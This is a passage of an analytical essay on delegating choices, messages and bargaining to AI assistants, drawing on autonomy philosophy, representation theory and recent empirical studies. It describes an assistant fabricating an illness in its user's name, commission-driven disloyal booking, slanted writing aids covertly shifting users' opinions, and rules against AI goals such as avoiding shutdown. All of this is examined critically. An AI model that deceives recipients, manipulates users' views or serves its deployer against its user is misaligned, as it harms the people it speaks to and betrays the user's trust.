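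Many people would still dispute where the limit lies. Some people let their parents choose a spouse and endorse the practice on reflection, so Dworkin's account gives no general reason to call them less autonomous. Writers on relational autonomy would ask whether a daughter could refuse without losing her home and family. Raz's limit leaves open how far a person may decide for herself which matters are too important to delegate. If that is entirely up to her, Mara can delegate the marriage proposal too. If it isn't, someone has to tell her that she is wrong about her own life, which is awkward for a defender of autonomy.

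### Testing the accounts on a proxy

On Frankfurt's account, a proxy can fail its user even if it always picks what the user would have picked. His unwilling addict takes a drug despite wanting to resist it, so a proxy that perfectly predicted his behaviour would buy it for him. To serve him, the proxy would have to predict the choice he wants to make, which may differ from the one he would make.

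Even if a software proxy always predicts the choice Mara would endorse, letting it choose doesn't give her everything that choosing for herself would. When her preference is already settled, such as how she takes her coffee, it is hard to name anything she loses. When she hasn't made up her mind, such as about which job to take, the proxy predicts the conclusion she would reach by thinking it through, but she never does that thinking. She gets the right job but can't tell her sister why she took it, and she doesn't learn what making the choice would have taught her about herself.

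The prediction also becomes harder to define as time passes. Mara would have changed if she had spent ten years making her own choices. The proxy can predict the choices of the person she would have become, or those of the actual Mara, whose tastes formed under its decisions.

A more realistic proxy gets 95% of her choices right. If it makes 1,000 choices a year, 50 are not the ones she would have made. Whether that matters depends on which 50. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 are important. If the proxy is equally likely to get any choice wrong, she can expect one important error a year, and the chance of at least one is about 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰).

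The software's errors probably won't be spread evenly across Mara's choices, because a program that learns from her past will do worst when her situation is new or she has changed her mind. It could get 6 of the 20 important choices wrong and 44 of the other 980, and still be 95% accurate overall. Mara would do better to make those 20 herself than to spot-check all 1,000 at random, if she or the software can tell in advance which ones they are.

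A defender of the proxy can answer that Mara also makes choices she would reject on reflection. If she would make 80 such choices a year and the proxy makes only 50, the proxy serves her considered wishes better than she does. That is a good reason to use it for groceries. But Mara can recognise her own mistakes as hers, ask why she made them and perhaps change, while she learns mostly about the proxy from its mistakes.

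Drift is harder to detect. Each month, the proxy might alter 1% of the choices that still match what Mara originally wanted, always towards quieter evenings and cheaper food. Its choices would agree 99% with the previous month's, but after three years about 30% would differ from those she would have made at the start. If her tastes had shifted along with the proxy, its choices would still match her present wishes, and it would pass the test of reflective endorsement. Christman's question about how her tastes came about could reveal the drift, but Mara can answer it only if she has a record of what she used to want. She could keep one by writing down her preferences once a year, or by choosing everything herself for a week and seeing where she differs from the proxy.

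A person can sometimes govern herself by giving up control. Ulysses ordered his crew to tie him to the mast and ignore his pleas for release while the Sirens sang. Dworkin uses the story to separate autonomy from liberty. The ropes take away Ulysses' freedom of movement, but they serve a preference he has about his own preferences. Mara could do something similar by telling her assistant never to message her former partner after eleven at night, whatever she says later. This delegation is unusual because it is meant to stop her from revoking it.

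But if Mara learns at half past eleven that his mother is in hospital, she has good reason to write to him, and the software cannot easily distinguish this from the impulse it was set to block. Ulysses knew what the Sirens would do to him and that the ship would soon be out of earshot, whereas Mara's rule covers every night and every reason. If the software instead held each message for ten minutes and then let her send it if she still wanted to, it would stop most of the messages she fears and still let her respond to an emergency.

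### Disempowerment in real conversations

The largest body of evidence on how often people hand over judgement in ways that work against their own values comes from users of Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations from one week in December 2025. They treat a person as disempowered to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements do not reflect her values, or her actions do not fit her values.

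Sharma and colleagues give the example of someone who cares about a forest but has little time. He asks an AI to draft his public comment on a plan to clear it, and submits text that does not reflect his position. His beliefs and values are intact, but his action doesn't express them. Mara's client received something similar. Sharma and colleagues do not treat deference, or the loss of a skill such as navigating by the stars, as disempowering in itself. Their concept is therefore close to authenticity, with accurate beliefs added, but it leaves out Raz's range of options.

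To protect users' privacy, the researchers had software rate the conversations. One model removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a second, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the rest on a scale from none to severe. Claude mostly rated the potential for disempowerment, because a single conversation seldom reveals what a person values. The summary that Anthropic published with the study gives the following approximate rates.

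| Potential for | What counts as severe | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| False beliefs | The AI confirms delusions or invents information | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgements that are not the user's own | The user systematically hands moral judgement to the AI | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions that do not fit the user's values | The user hands over many decisions across different parts of life | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

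For delegation, the moderate rate for actions is at least as informative as the low severe rate that Anthropic emphasises. The moderate level already covers users who regularly hand over significant individual decisions, and conversations at that level are more than fifty times as common as severe ones. Topic also makes a large difference, with about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle showing moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with under 1% of those about software development.

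In the typical case of action distortion, a user asks what to say to a partner or relative, receives a complete script and seems to send it unchanged. Some users later told the chatbot that they regretted it, using phrases such as "it wasn't me". Signs that someone had acted against their values appeared in 0.018% of conversations, or about one in 5,600, and signs that someone had adopted a false belief appeared in 0.048%. Sharma and colleagues think both figures are probably lower bounds, because most people who regret a message have no reason to tell the chatbot.

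A user's approval in the moment is poor evidence of the reflective endorsement that Frankfurt and Dworkin had in mind. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a higher share of thumbs-up than average. The share was well below average when the user seemed to have acted against her values, but it stayed above average when she seemed to have adopted a false belief. Someone with a false belief may go on approving because she doesn't know she is mistaken.

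These results support the worry that assistants influence the judgement they are supposed to serve, but they can't show how large the effect is. Sharma and colleagues could not follow users from one conversation to the next, so they could not observe whether assistants slowly shape users' tastes. More than 95% of the model's ratings fell within one level of a human's, which is a loose standard on a scale with only four levels. The study also has no comparison group. People regret messages that they wrote themselves or that a friend dictated, and nobody knows whether they regret those more or less often than messages an assistant wrote. The rates in the rated sample rose between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers could not tell whether the model, the users or the choice of what to rate had changed.

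Anthropic stresses that the users asked for verdicts and scripts, which Claude gave them, and were not passive victims of manipulation. This exposes a difficulty for *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how Anthropic wants its models to behave. It tells Claude to let users decide matters that belong to their own lives. When a programmer wants a bug fixed in a way Claude disagrees with, Claude may voice its concerns but should try to fix it her way.

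This protects a user who wants to decide from software that would override her choice. It helps less when a user asks whether to leave her husband and wants a one-word answer. Answering respects her request, and refusing may treat her as unable to choose her own advisers. Under the document, Claude should also consider the user's long-term flourishing and can accept reliance that she would endorse on reflection, so it has grounds for asking what matters to her before offering an opinion. But if she has thought about it and still wants a verdict, she is in the monk's position, and on Dworkin's account she has not given up her autonomy by asking.

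### What people want to keep for themselves

Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, surveyed 289 American adults who had already used AI. Each respondent considered nine tasks, one from each of nine areas of life, and rated how much of each task an AI should do, from 0 (none) to 4 (all of it), if it could do the whole task. Travel averaged 2.40 and communication 2.37, while mental health and emotional support had the lowest average, 1.51. Respondents wanted no AI involvement in 32% of the mental health tasks, compared with 10% of the travel tasks. They chose complete delegation for 15% of all tasks.

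This ordering broadly fits Raz's distinction between matters where a good result is what counts and matters where it is important to decide for oneself, but the reasons behind it fit less well. Wheeler and colleagues used a statistical model to find which factors were associated with wanting more automation when other factors were held equal. Each extra point of trust in the AI, on a five-point scale, was associated with a score 0.47 higher on the automation scale. Each extra point of worry that life would become less exciting or fulfilling was associated with a score only 0.08 lower. Whether the task affected the respondent's long-term well-being or identity made no detectable difference.

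The study may have understated how much people care about keeping the choices that make them who they are. Its model adjusted for the area of life, so the large gap between travel and mental health could not appear as an effect of identity. The tasks were also hypothetical and mostly chores or services, and none resembled a marriage proposal. Still, the strong link with trust suggests that many people keep a task because they doubt the software will do it well. If so, they may hand over more as the software improves, including decisions they would have good reason to make themselves even if the software could act for them perfectly.

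Wheeler and colleagues also asked respondents who wanted at least some AI involvement how the AI should do the task. In 48% of the usable answers, people wanted it to carry out the task or produce the result itself, and in 66% they wanted it to help or work alongside them. Many answers included both. One respondent wanted the software to work "autonomously, but I want to approve and review major changes". The researchers call the general preference "bounded autonomy", meaning that software works independently while people keep control of the important decisions.

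That description is stronger than the answers support, since only 8.8% explicitly reserved review, approval or the final say. Others may have assumed they would have such control, as some of the students at Virginia Tech seem to have done before their email went out.

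## Writing and speaking in someone's name

A badly chosen flight mostly affects Mara, but a message from her address also affects the person who reads it. Her client took the words as hers and wished her a quick recovery. To represent someone is to speak or act so that your words or acts count as theirs. Whether the assistant's words should count as Mara's depends on what kind of representative it was and what it said for her.

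### Five kinds of representative

Hanna Pitkin's *The Concept of Representation* (1967), a standard work of political theory, describes representing as making present someone who is not literally there. Pitkin wrote mostly about legislators, and she examined whether they should act as delegates, who follow their constituents' instructions, or as trustees, who use their own judgement about what is good for the people they represent. She thought both views fail in their pure form, because someone who only carries out orders is closer to a tool than to a representative, and someone who ignores people's wishes altogether has stopped representing them. She concluded that representatives must act in the interest of the people they represent, stay responsive to them and have good reasons for departing from what they want.

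Three more roles are familiar from private life. A scribe takes down the principal's own words. A ghostwriter writes words that the principal reads and adopts. A proxy decides as the absent person would have decided, which is called substituted judgement in medical ethics. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* divides substituted judgement into the factual question of what this patient would have chosen here if she could, and the moral claim that the right decision is the choice she would have made.

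A trustee and a proxy can easily write different messages for the same person. Suppose that Mara grovels whenever she is late. A proxy would grovel to her client as she would, while a trustee would send two plain lines because they make her look more competent.

An assistant can fill all five roles in one afternoon. It is a scribe when Mara dictates a message, and a ghostwriter when she asks for a draft and reads it before it goes out. If she has told it to decline all Friday meetings and it does so without showing her each reply, it is a delegate. If she tells it to "deal with my inbox", it is a trustee or a proxy, and she probably hasn't considered which. The instruction to "sort it out" on the night of the cancelled flight left the same question open.

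As software becomes more independent, it tends to act less like a scribe and more like a trustee or proxy, but its independence and its role can vary separately. An out-of-office reply can run unsupervised for two weeks while only repeating what its user typed, and a ghostwriter may use a great deal of judgement without ever sending anything.

In *Avatar Intelligence*, Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026) want personal assistants to become proxies, which must decide "as the user would" as well as write in her style. They describe four levels. At the first, software automates fragments of a task and the user makes the decisions. At the second, it takes on longer jobs while she steers. At the third, it makes the routine decisions itself and stops at a few checkpoints. At the fourth, it handles everything within the areas she has delegated, and she audits the results. Wu and colleagues place Muse and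 Dots between the second and third levels.

*Avatar Intelligence* proposes that an avatar, like an ordinary representative, should have no more authority than the person it represents. An avatar acting for a project manager may postpone an internal launch because of a defect, but it may not overrule the engineers who reported the defect or change what the sales team promised a customer, because the manager could not do so either. The paper is a position paper without experiments, so it gives no evidence that software can decide as a particular user would.

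### What the speaker has to supply

In *How to Do Things with Words* (1962), the philosopher J. L. Austin pointed out that people perform acts by speaking, such as promising or naming a ship, and that these acts can fail in two ways. If a passer-by smashes a bottle on a ship and announces a name, the act misfires and the ship has no new name. If someone promises to repay a loan without intending to, the promise is real but insincere. Software that speaks for a user can produce both kinds of failure, and what the user must contribute to avoid them depends on the act.

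To assert something is to present it as true and vouch for it. Timothy Williamson argued in *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000) that people should assert only what they know, while other philosophers require only a well-founded belief. Mara can meet either standard by approving a draft if she reads it and can judge whether it is true. Standing permission can also work for facts that the assistant can look up. If she has allowed it to tell colleagues when she is free, "Mara has no meetings on Thursday afternoon" is as reliable as her calendar. The assistant cannot tell from the calendar whether she is ill, which only she can confirm.

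On the usual definition, a person lies if she says something she believes to be false, intending someone else to believe it. Mara did not lie to her client, because she neither wrote the message nor knew about it. If the assistant had shown her the draft and she had approved it without reading it, she would have been careless, because she would have vouched for words she had not checked. If she had read it and sent it, she would have lied, and it would be no excuse that the software had made up the illness. Whether the assistant lied depends on whether software has beliefs and intentions in the relevant sense. Either way, the client was misled unnecessarily, since a cancelled flight is a good reason to be late.

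Now that the client has wished her well, Mara knows what he believes and that her assistant gave him that belief. If she writes back "much better, thanks", she tells the lie herself. Saying nothing is a little better, but it lets her benefit from a false belief that she could correct in one line.

Promises work differently, because an insincere promise still binds. John Searle, who developed Austin's theory in *Speech Acts* (1969), held that the essential part of a promise is undertaking an obligation. Mara can therefore let an assistant promise on her behalf without forming each intention herself, as a company lets its sales staff promise delivery dates. But she has to find out what it promised. If the assistant tells the client that revised figures will arrive by Friday and doesn't tell her, she will break a promise she did not know she had made. Standing permission to make promises should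 therefore come with a limit on what the assistant may promise and a list of what it has promised. Wu and colleagues give a good example of how such a list can be used. A user promised weeks ago to attend a parent–teacher meeting, and a work trip now conflicts with it. The avatar looks for a later departure before it considers moving the meeting, and if neither can be moved, it asks the user.

Someone who apologises admits that she did something wrong, takes the blame and expresses regret, so she has to know what she did and feel some regret. A ghostwriter can help a person who feels sorry but cannot find the words, because she may recognise her own regret in a draft. People have long bought cards with printed verses. *Human 2.0?*, a review of research on AI and well-being, describes a randomised trial in which software suggested wording to people who were replying to someone in distress.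 They expressed more empathy than a control group, and those who had found it hardest gained the most. The trial measured the empathy they expressed, which may not match what they felt.

Giving an assistant standing permission to apologise cannot make the user regret a particular mistake. If Mara forgets her mother's birthday and the assistant apologises before she notices, nobody has felt any regret when the message arrives. "Sorry for the slow reply" doesn't require regret, since everyone treats it as a courtesy. An airline's apology for a delay falls between the two, because passengers mainly want the company to admit fault and put it right.

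This is a problem for the measure of progress that Wu and colleagues propose. They score an assistant by *U* − *λP*, where *U* is the value it delivers after its running costs (scaled to lie between −1 and 1), *P* is the user's effort in supervising it relative to doing the job alone, and *λ* is the weight given to that effort. If Mara spends as long on a drafted apology as she would have spent writing one, *P* is 1 and the assistant's score falls by *λ*. Yet her attention is much of what her mother wants from the apology. An evaluator could count that attention as part of *U*, but would first have to know which messages are ones where the recipient wants the sender's attention.

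Consent changes what other people may do. A patient who consents to an operation makes it permissible for a surgeon to cut her open. She must be competent, act voluntarily and understand what she is permitting. Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp, in *A History and Theory of Informed Consent* (1986), distinguished a person's real authorisation of something from consent that merely satisfies an institution's rules. Mara's tap on the voucher was at most consent of the second kind. The airline could record that she had agreed, but she had not authorised the loss of her refund in any sense that respects her judgement. (Whether the tap binds her in law is a separate matter.)

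She could have given real consent in advance to the kinds of action she already understood, such as any free rebooking on the same day. Advance consent is worth much less when people need to be able to change their minds at the last moment, as with surgery or sex, or when she can't foresee important details.

### Whether to tell the recipient

People infer things from a message that it doesn't state. Someone who receives a long, careful letter assumes that the sender spent an hour writing it. If software wrote it in four seconds, his assumption is false even though every sentence in the letter is true. If he had known, he might also have phoned to check a surprising claim, or kept a confidence to himself because he didn't want it in the assistant's records.

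Those who think senders need not disclose AI help can argue that the recipient needs to know only whether the sender stands behind the words. Politicians don't name their speechwriters when they give a speech, and people don't disclose using a spelling checker. A label such as "written with AI" covers everything from a corrected comma to a message that no human has seen, so the reader learns very little from it. It may also harm people with good reasons to use help, such as a dyslexic employee or someone writing in her third language.

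The harm to senders who admit using AI is well documented. *The Transparency Dilemma* (Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann, 2025) found in 13 experiments that people who disclosed their use of AI were trusted less than people who did not. Research summarised in *Standard-Anchored Delegation in Teachers' Use of Generative AI* (2026) found that recipients take disclosed use as a sign of low effort and insincerity. Users find AI writing tools acceptable for formal messages but inauthentic for messages to people they are close to.

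Recipients' reactions also seem to depend on the message's purpose. In *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication* (2025), researchers showed people messages of thanks, apology, boasting and blame, some with a note that AI had helped to write parts of them. They predicted that the note would make senders who gave thanks or apologised seem less warm, but not those who boasted or blamed. They concluded overall that people treat labelled messages as weaker evidence of the sender's moral character. This fits the analysis of apologies, since a reader who wants to know whether someone is sorry has less to go on if software chose the words.

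People who suspect that someone is using AI to write messages can think less of that person, even when no message is labelled as AI-written. In *Artificial intelligence in communication impacts language and social relationships* (2023), Hohenstein, Kizilcec and colleagues had 219 pairs of strangers discuss a policy issue by text. Some could use "smart replies", the short ready-made answers that many messaging apps offer. The more a participant thought their partner was using smart replies, the less cooperative and likeable they found the partner. But partners who actually used more of them received better ratings, probably because the suggestions were cheerful. Participants were poor at telling who used them (the correlation between suspected and actual use was 0.22).

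The result on actual use is the stronger of the two, because the researchers randomly assigned access to the suggestions. They only observed suspicion, so partners may have drawn it by being cold or clumsy, and would have been disliked anyway. Smart replies are also only a few words long, and a fully written apology might be received worse. Still, the findings suggest that if people don't disclose their use of software and recipients can't tell who used it, recipients will also think less of some people who wrote their own messages.

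The better rule is to disclose software's role when the recipient would otherwise be wrong about something he relies on. Mara need not mention that software drafted a message if she read it and stands behind it, unless the message matters mainly as a sign of her own feeling or effort. If nobody has read the message, she should disclose that. Secretaries once marked letters "dictated but not read", and British offices still put "p.p." beside a signature to show that someone else signed. With the note "Sent by Mara's assistant; she has not seen this", her client would have known how far to trust the news of her illness. Some senders would use such a note to avoid responsibility for their mail, but recipients can discourage this by treating the note as mildly rude, as many did with "dictated but not read".

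### How drafts change the writer

A user who approves a draft is supposed to compare it with what she thinks. This works less well if the draft has already influenced what she thinks.

*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote alone. The others received suggestions from GPT-3, an early language model, which the researchers had secretly instructed to argue for one side. Compared with people who wrote alone, those with the favourable model were about twice as likely to argue that social media is good, and those with the critical model about twice as likely to argue that it is bad. In a survey afterwards, 45% of the group with the favourable model said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written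 alone.

Laziness explains only part of this. Participants wrote 63% of their sentences without any help and took only 11.5% entirely from the model's suggestions. The model still affected the posts of people who spent four to six minutes writing five sentences. Few participants noticed the slant, and when the suggestions opposed their own view, only 30% thought them unbalanced.

Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues, some of whom had worked on the earlier experiment, reported two more in *Science Advances* in March 2026. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in schools, some of them with suggestions slanted in its favour (Dolan, 2026, *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*). Those who saw the suggestions ended up nearly half a point more favourable to testing, on a five-point scale, than those who wrote alone. The shift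 appeared even among the roughly 30% who accepted none of the suggestions. Another group read the same arguments as a list before writing, and their opinions shifted less, so the arguments alone do not explain the whole effect.

In the second experiment, the researchers recorded the opinions of 1,097 people weeks beforehand, then had them write about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Opinions again moved towards the software's position. Telling people about the bias, whether before or after they wrote, did not reduce the shift. About three-quarters of those who received suggestions called them reasonable and balanced, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

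In all three experiments, the researchers deliberately slanted the model, so the results show what a biased writing aid can do, not how far ordinary products shift their users' opinions. The researchers also did not check whether the new opinions lasted. But the results weaken the case for relying on a user's approval as a safeguard. Suppose Mara uses a slanted assistant to write to her local council about a new road and comes to agree with the letter as she writes it. She believes every word, so her assertions are sincere. If she would object on learning how she came to believe them, they are still not quite her own by the test Christman proposed for desires.

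Writing aids also change people's style without anyone intending it. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, had 60 Indians and 58 Americans write four short English texts, with or without suggestions from the model GPT-4o. The researchers then trained a simple program to predict each writer's country. For one of the texts, an email asking a boss for two weeks' leave, the program was correct 82.9% of the time when people had written alone and 60% when they had used suggestions, where chance would be about 50%. The Indian writers moved towards the Americans' unaided style more than the Americans moved towards theirs.

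Grammar correction does not explain the change, because the suggestions did not significantly reduce the Indians' errors. The content changed too. Indians who described the festival of Diwali on their own mentioned worshipping the goddess Laxmi, whereas those with suggestions wrote more about sweets, gifts and family gatherings. The samples were small, particularly for the emails, and some writers may welcome a more American style when writing to an American boss. Still, unlike a ghostwriter who knows his client and tries to sound like her, a model that serves everyone tends to make its users sound alike.

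### Imitating one particular person

A developer can try to solve this by building a model of the individual user, often called a digital twin. A proxy needs one because it has to predict what this user would say, not just what people usually say.

Joon Sung Park and colleagues reported promising early results with AI twins in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024). They interviewed more than 1,000 Americans for two hours each, gave the transcripts to a language model and had it predict each person's answers to a large social survey. The twins reached a relative accuracy of 85%, which *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) explains is the twin's accuracy divided by the person's own consistency when answering the same questions again two weeks later. For example, a twin that matches 68% of a person's answers scores 85% if the person repeats 80% of them. According to *Can Your AI Twin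 Meet People for You?* (2026), a later version that combined interviews with surveys matched 72.8% of answers, against 79.5% for the people themselves, a relative accuracy of about 92%.

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, asked how much of such accuracy comes from knowing the individual. They used twins built from people's answers to more than 500 questions about their personality, thinking, finances and background. In 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, people and their twins answered the same questions, on subjects from politics to luxury goods. The researchers then repeated the comparison with less information about each person.

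| What the model knew | Accuracy | Correlation with the real people |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random answers) | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Nothing (language model's own answers) | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Over 500 personal answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Accuracy here measures how close the twin's answer was to the person's. If a person chose 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and her twin chose 6, the twin scored 0.833. Even random answers do fairly well because they get partial credit for being close. The personal detail added almost nothing to what the model could predict from age, sex, income and similar traits.

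The correlation measures whether people who differ from the average have twins that differ in the same direction. If Mara is unusually cautious with money, her twin should be more cautious than most twins. The full twins had the highest correlation, but at 0.197 it accounts for only about 4% of the differences between people. Peng and colleagues also found that the twins varied too little, relied on stereotypes and were more rational than the people they copied.

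Both sets of results can be true. A model that predicts what most people would say will usually be right about Mara, because she usually agrees with them. It will do worst where she is unusual, which is where she most needs a representative who knows her. Peng and colleagues built their twins from questionnaires, and a model with ten years of her email might do better. But *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) argues that richer descriptions of a person still fail to make a model faithful to the individual.

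In *The Ethics of Personalised Digital Duplicates* (2024), John Danaher and Sven Nyholm consider a digital duplicate of a person permissible if that person has given informed consent to its creation and continued use, it does at least some good, third parties know they are dealing with a duplicate, someone has taken proper steps against harm, and the situation does not call for the real person's presence. Mara's assistant failed the condition about third parties when it wrote to her client as if it were her. Even a very good duplicate would fail the last condition if it attended her father's funeral by video in her place.

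In a companion article, Danaher and Nyholm ask whether duplicates could make people less valuable by making them less scarce. A client may value an hour with Mara partly because she has few hours to give. If forty copies of her can hold forty meetings at once, the client has little reason to feel valued when invited to talk to one of them.

### Predicting what a patient would want

The case for a software proxy is strongest for people who cannot speak for themselves. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) begins with a 26-year-old woman who is in a persistent vegetative state after a cardiac arrest. She left no instructions, and her husband and parents disagree about whether she would want tube feeding to continue. Relatives often misjudge what a patient would want. A review by David Shalowitz and colleagues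 (2006) found that they were right 68% of the time, and Earp and colleagues report that they do only slightly better than chance when it is unclear which treatment is medically indicated. Many relatives also find the responsibility very distressing.

Annette Rid and David Wendler had earlier proposed using surveys to predict a patient's wishes from those of people of similar age, sex and background. Critics objected that respecting a patient requires deciding according to her own values, and that statistics about other young women do not reveal them. Earp and colleagues therefore suggested training a language model on the patient's own material, such as emails, medical records, past treatment decisions and answers to questions about hypothetical illnesses. The model could also predict how she would want the decision made, for instance whether she would rather leave it to her husband even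 if he might get it wrong.

Georg Starke and Ralf Jox, two critics of the idea, replied that a language model may contradict itself when a question is reworded, and that it cannot grasp a patient's reasons as someone who shared her life can. They later helped build a preliminary version with somewhat different methods. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) note in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* that it was up to 70.6% accurate. Its developers say this is as good as or better than typical estimates of relatives' accuracy, but even at its best it was wrong in about three cases out of ten.

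Nobody can check such a prediction in the cases that matter, because the patient may never recover, and if she does, the illness may have changed what she wants. Researchers can only test the software on healthy people who imagine being ill, or on patients shortly before they lose capacity. Earp and colleagues accept this but reply that relatives' predictions can't be checked either, so the fair comparison is between imperfect guesses. This is a good reply about accuracy, but it doesn't fully answer the objection about understanding. A husband who guesses wrongly can still explain his decision to her parents by telling them what she once said to him, and some patients would rather have that than a slightly more accurate prediction. A patient who feels this way can say so in advance, and her relative's decision should then take priority over the software's prediction.

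Angela Ballantyne and Rochelle Style suggested using the predictor earlier, to draft a person's advance instructions while she can still read and correct them. The software would then be a ghostwriter rather than a proxy, and the finished document would carry her own authority. Mara could make the same change for nearly everything her assistant does. A proxy for an unconscious patient is justified because nobody can ask her, but Mara's assistant could have asked her, since she was holding her phone on the evening her client learned that she was ill.

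## Loyalty when an assistant bargains for its user

Mara's assistant accepted a voucher from the airline when it could have gotten her cash. It may have misjudged which was worth more to her. Or its deployer may earn something whenever a passenger takes a voucher, and may have set up the assistant to favor vouchers. The assistant was disloyal only in the second case, even though Mara ends up with the same voucher in both.

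A loyal agent acts for the person it represents even when that person's interests conflict with its own or a third party's. Software can be disloyal without having motives, because loyalty depends on whose interests its choices serve in such a conflict. The competing interest usually belongs to the company that supplies the software.

### Loyalty, obedience and competence

An assistant can obey its user and still be disloyal. Suppose Mara asks for a hotel near her client for under $150, and six qualify. The assistant books one at $140 that pays its deployer a commission, although an equally good one next door costs $115. It has followed her instruction, but it has spent an extra $25 of her money for its deployer's benefit. The more choices an instruction leaves to the assistant, the more opportunities it has to do this.

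Competence is skill at getting what the user wants. A loyal assistant may lack this skill and overpay because it compares prices badly. A skilled but disloyal assistant may be worse for the user, since it can use its skill against her.

One way to tell a disloyal choice from an incompetent one is to ask whether the assistant would make the same choice without the competing interest. If it would still take a voucher when the deployer earned nothing from vouchers, its judgement is at fault. Mara cannot run this test herself because she does not know what the deployer earns and cannot change it.

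### What a human fiduciary owes

The law has long dealt with people who must trust someone they cannot easily check. A fiduciary, such as a trustee, lawyer or company director, undertakes to act for another person, the principal, in a position of trust. Without the principal's informed consent, a fiduciary may not act where her own interest conflicts with the principal's, keep a profit she makes from her position, or act for both sides of a deal. She must also keep the principal's secrets. She usually owes a duty of care and skill too, but it concerns competence rather than loyalty.

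Courts apply the rules on loyalty strictly. In *Keech v Sandford* (1726), a trustee held the lease of a market for a child. When the landlord refused to renew it for the child, the trustee took the new lease himself. The court made him hand over the lease and its profits, even though the child could not have obtained it. If trustees could keep such leases, nobody could be sure how hard they had tried to renew them for their beneficiaries. The rule removes the temptation to try less hard, which is easier than proving that a trustee gave in to it.

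Noam Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2025) applies the law and economics of agency to software. Kolt identifies problems of loyalty, unequal information and discretion that AI agents share with human ones. He doubts that the usual remedies of incentives, monitoring and enforcement will work as well on software that decides very fast and in ways people cannot easily interpret.

Some fiduciary duties carry over to assistants more easily than others. An assistant has no bank account, so the ban on secret profits makes sense only for the company behind it. That company can build several of the duties into the product, such as by hiding a user's budget from the other party or showing any commission before she approves a purchase. Informed consent is harder to carry over. A line about "partner payments" in the terms of service would satisfy the company's procedures, but few users would understand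 what they were accepting.

Software has no professional licence or reputation among colleagues to lose, so penalties have to fall on its supplier. One change to its settings can also make it act against millions of users at once, whereas a crooked broker harms only her own clients. But an auditor can give software the same task a thousand times and vary only the commission, which nobody can do with a broker.

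### Where a supplier's interests conflict with the user's

Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025), in *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, distinguish representatives, who act for one principal, as a lawyer should, from go-betweens, who move between several, as a matchmaker does. They describe today's large internet platforms as go-betweens that extract value from both sides and largely determine how they can deal with each other. They expect the first successful AI agents to be "platform agents" that work the same way, because the platform companies already have the users, the data and the money.

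Commissions create the simplest conflict. Suppose two flights suit Mara equally well, one at $210 that pays no commission and one at $230 that pays the assistant's deployer 5%. If the assistant books the second, Mara pays $20 more and the deployer earns $11.50. A human travel agent faces the same temptation, but a customer can look up the fares herself. Kapoor and colleagues argue that people who leave everyday purchases to a software agent will have fewer and fewer occasions to make such checks.

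Advertising also changes when software does the searching. On a search page, Mara can recognise a labelled advertisement and scroll past it. If her assistant reads the page and returns three options, an advertiser would want to pay for a place among the three, or for a more favourable description. Kapoor and colleagues add that advertisers now rely mostly on statistical patterns, which have little effect on any one person, but that an agent that has handled someone's affairs for years could tailor its persuasion to that person.

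A supplier may also have its own shop or preferred partners. An agreement like Meta's with easyJet can favour the partner even without a commission, because an assistant that books smoothly with one airline but keeps failing on another's website will tend to send users to the first.

The same model may also negotiate for both sides of a deal. This need not create a conflict of interest, because two copies with separate instructions can keep their users' information separate, as two lawyers who trained at the same university can. A conflict arises if the supplier stores both parties' limits where either copy can reach them, or charges a fee for each completed sale and so gains from deals that one party should have refused. Using the same model creates another risk even if the supplier is honest, because a seller could run a thousand practice negotiations against a copy of Mara's assistant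 and learn which opening offer works best on it.

Kapoor and colleagues want developers to build "agent advocates" instead, which users control and which act only for them. These agents would run on the user's own device or in an encrypted private cloud, preferably on openly available models, and could carry credentials certifying that they have a fiduciary duty to the user. Competition regulators would stop platforms from blocking these agents.

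They acknowledge that the makers of such advocates would face the same commercial pressures as everyone else, and that nobody has solved the technical problem of ensuring an agent's loyalty. Software that runs on a phone is also usually weaker than software in a data centre, so a user may have to accept a less competent agent to get a loyal one.

### The rules that OpenAI and Anthropic have written

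The October 2025 Model Spec has a rule called "No other objectives", which neither users nor deployers can override. The rule allows OpenAI's models to pursue only goals that follow from their instructions. They may not adopt goals of their own, such as avoiding shutdown or enforcing the law, and they may not try to generate revenue for OpenAI or any other supplier of language models.

In OpenAI's example, a user on the free plan asks about upgrading. She needs quick coding hints and help with emails, and she has little money. The model should compare the plans and tell her that the free one may well be enough. It may recommend a paid plan that clearly suits a user's needs, but otherwise it should avoid steering people towards one because of the conflict of interest. In a 2026 account of the Model Spec, OpenAI describes the rule as a commitment to optimise answers for the user's benefit,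 not for revenue or for time on the site that doesn't benefit the user.

The rule leaves a large gap, because deployers can give the model goals too. In another example, a store called Acme deploys the model and tells it not to bring up other stores and to steer customers back to Acme's goods. OpenAI wants the model to comply. This is harmless on Acme's website, where customers know whose assistant they are talking to. It would matter more if a package holiday company used the same model for a product it advertised as the user's personal travel assistant.

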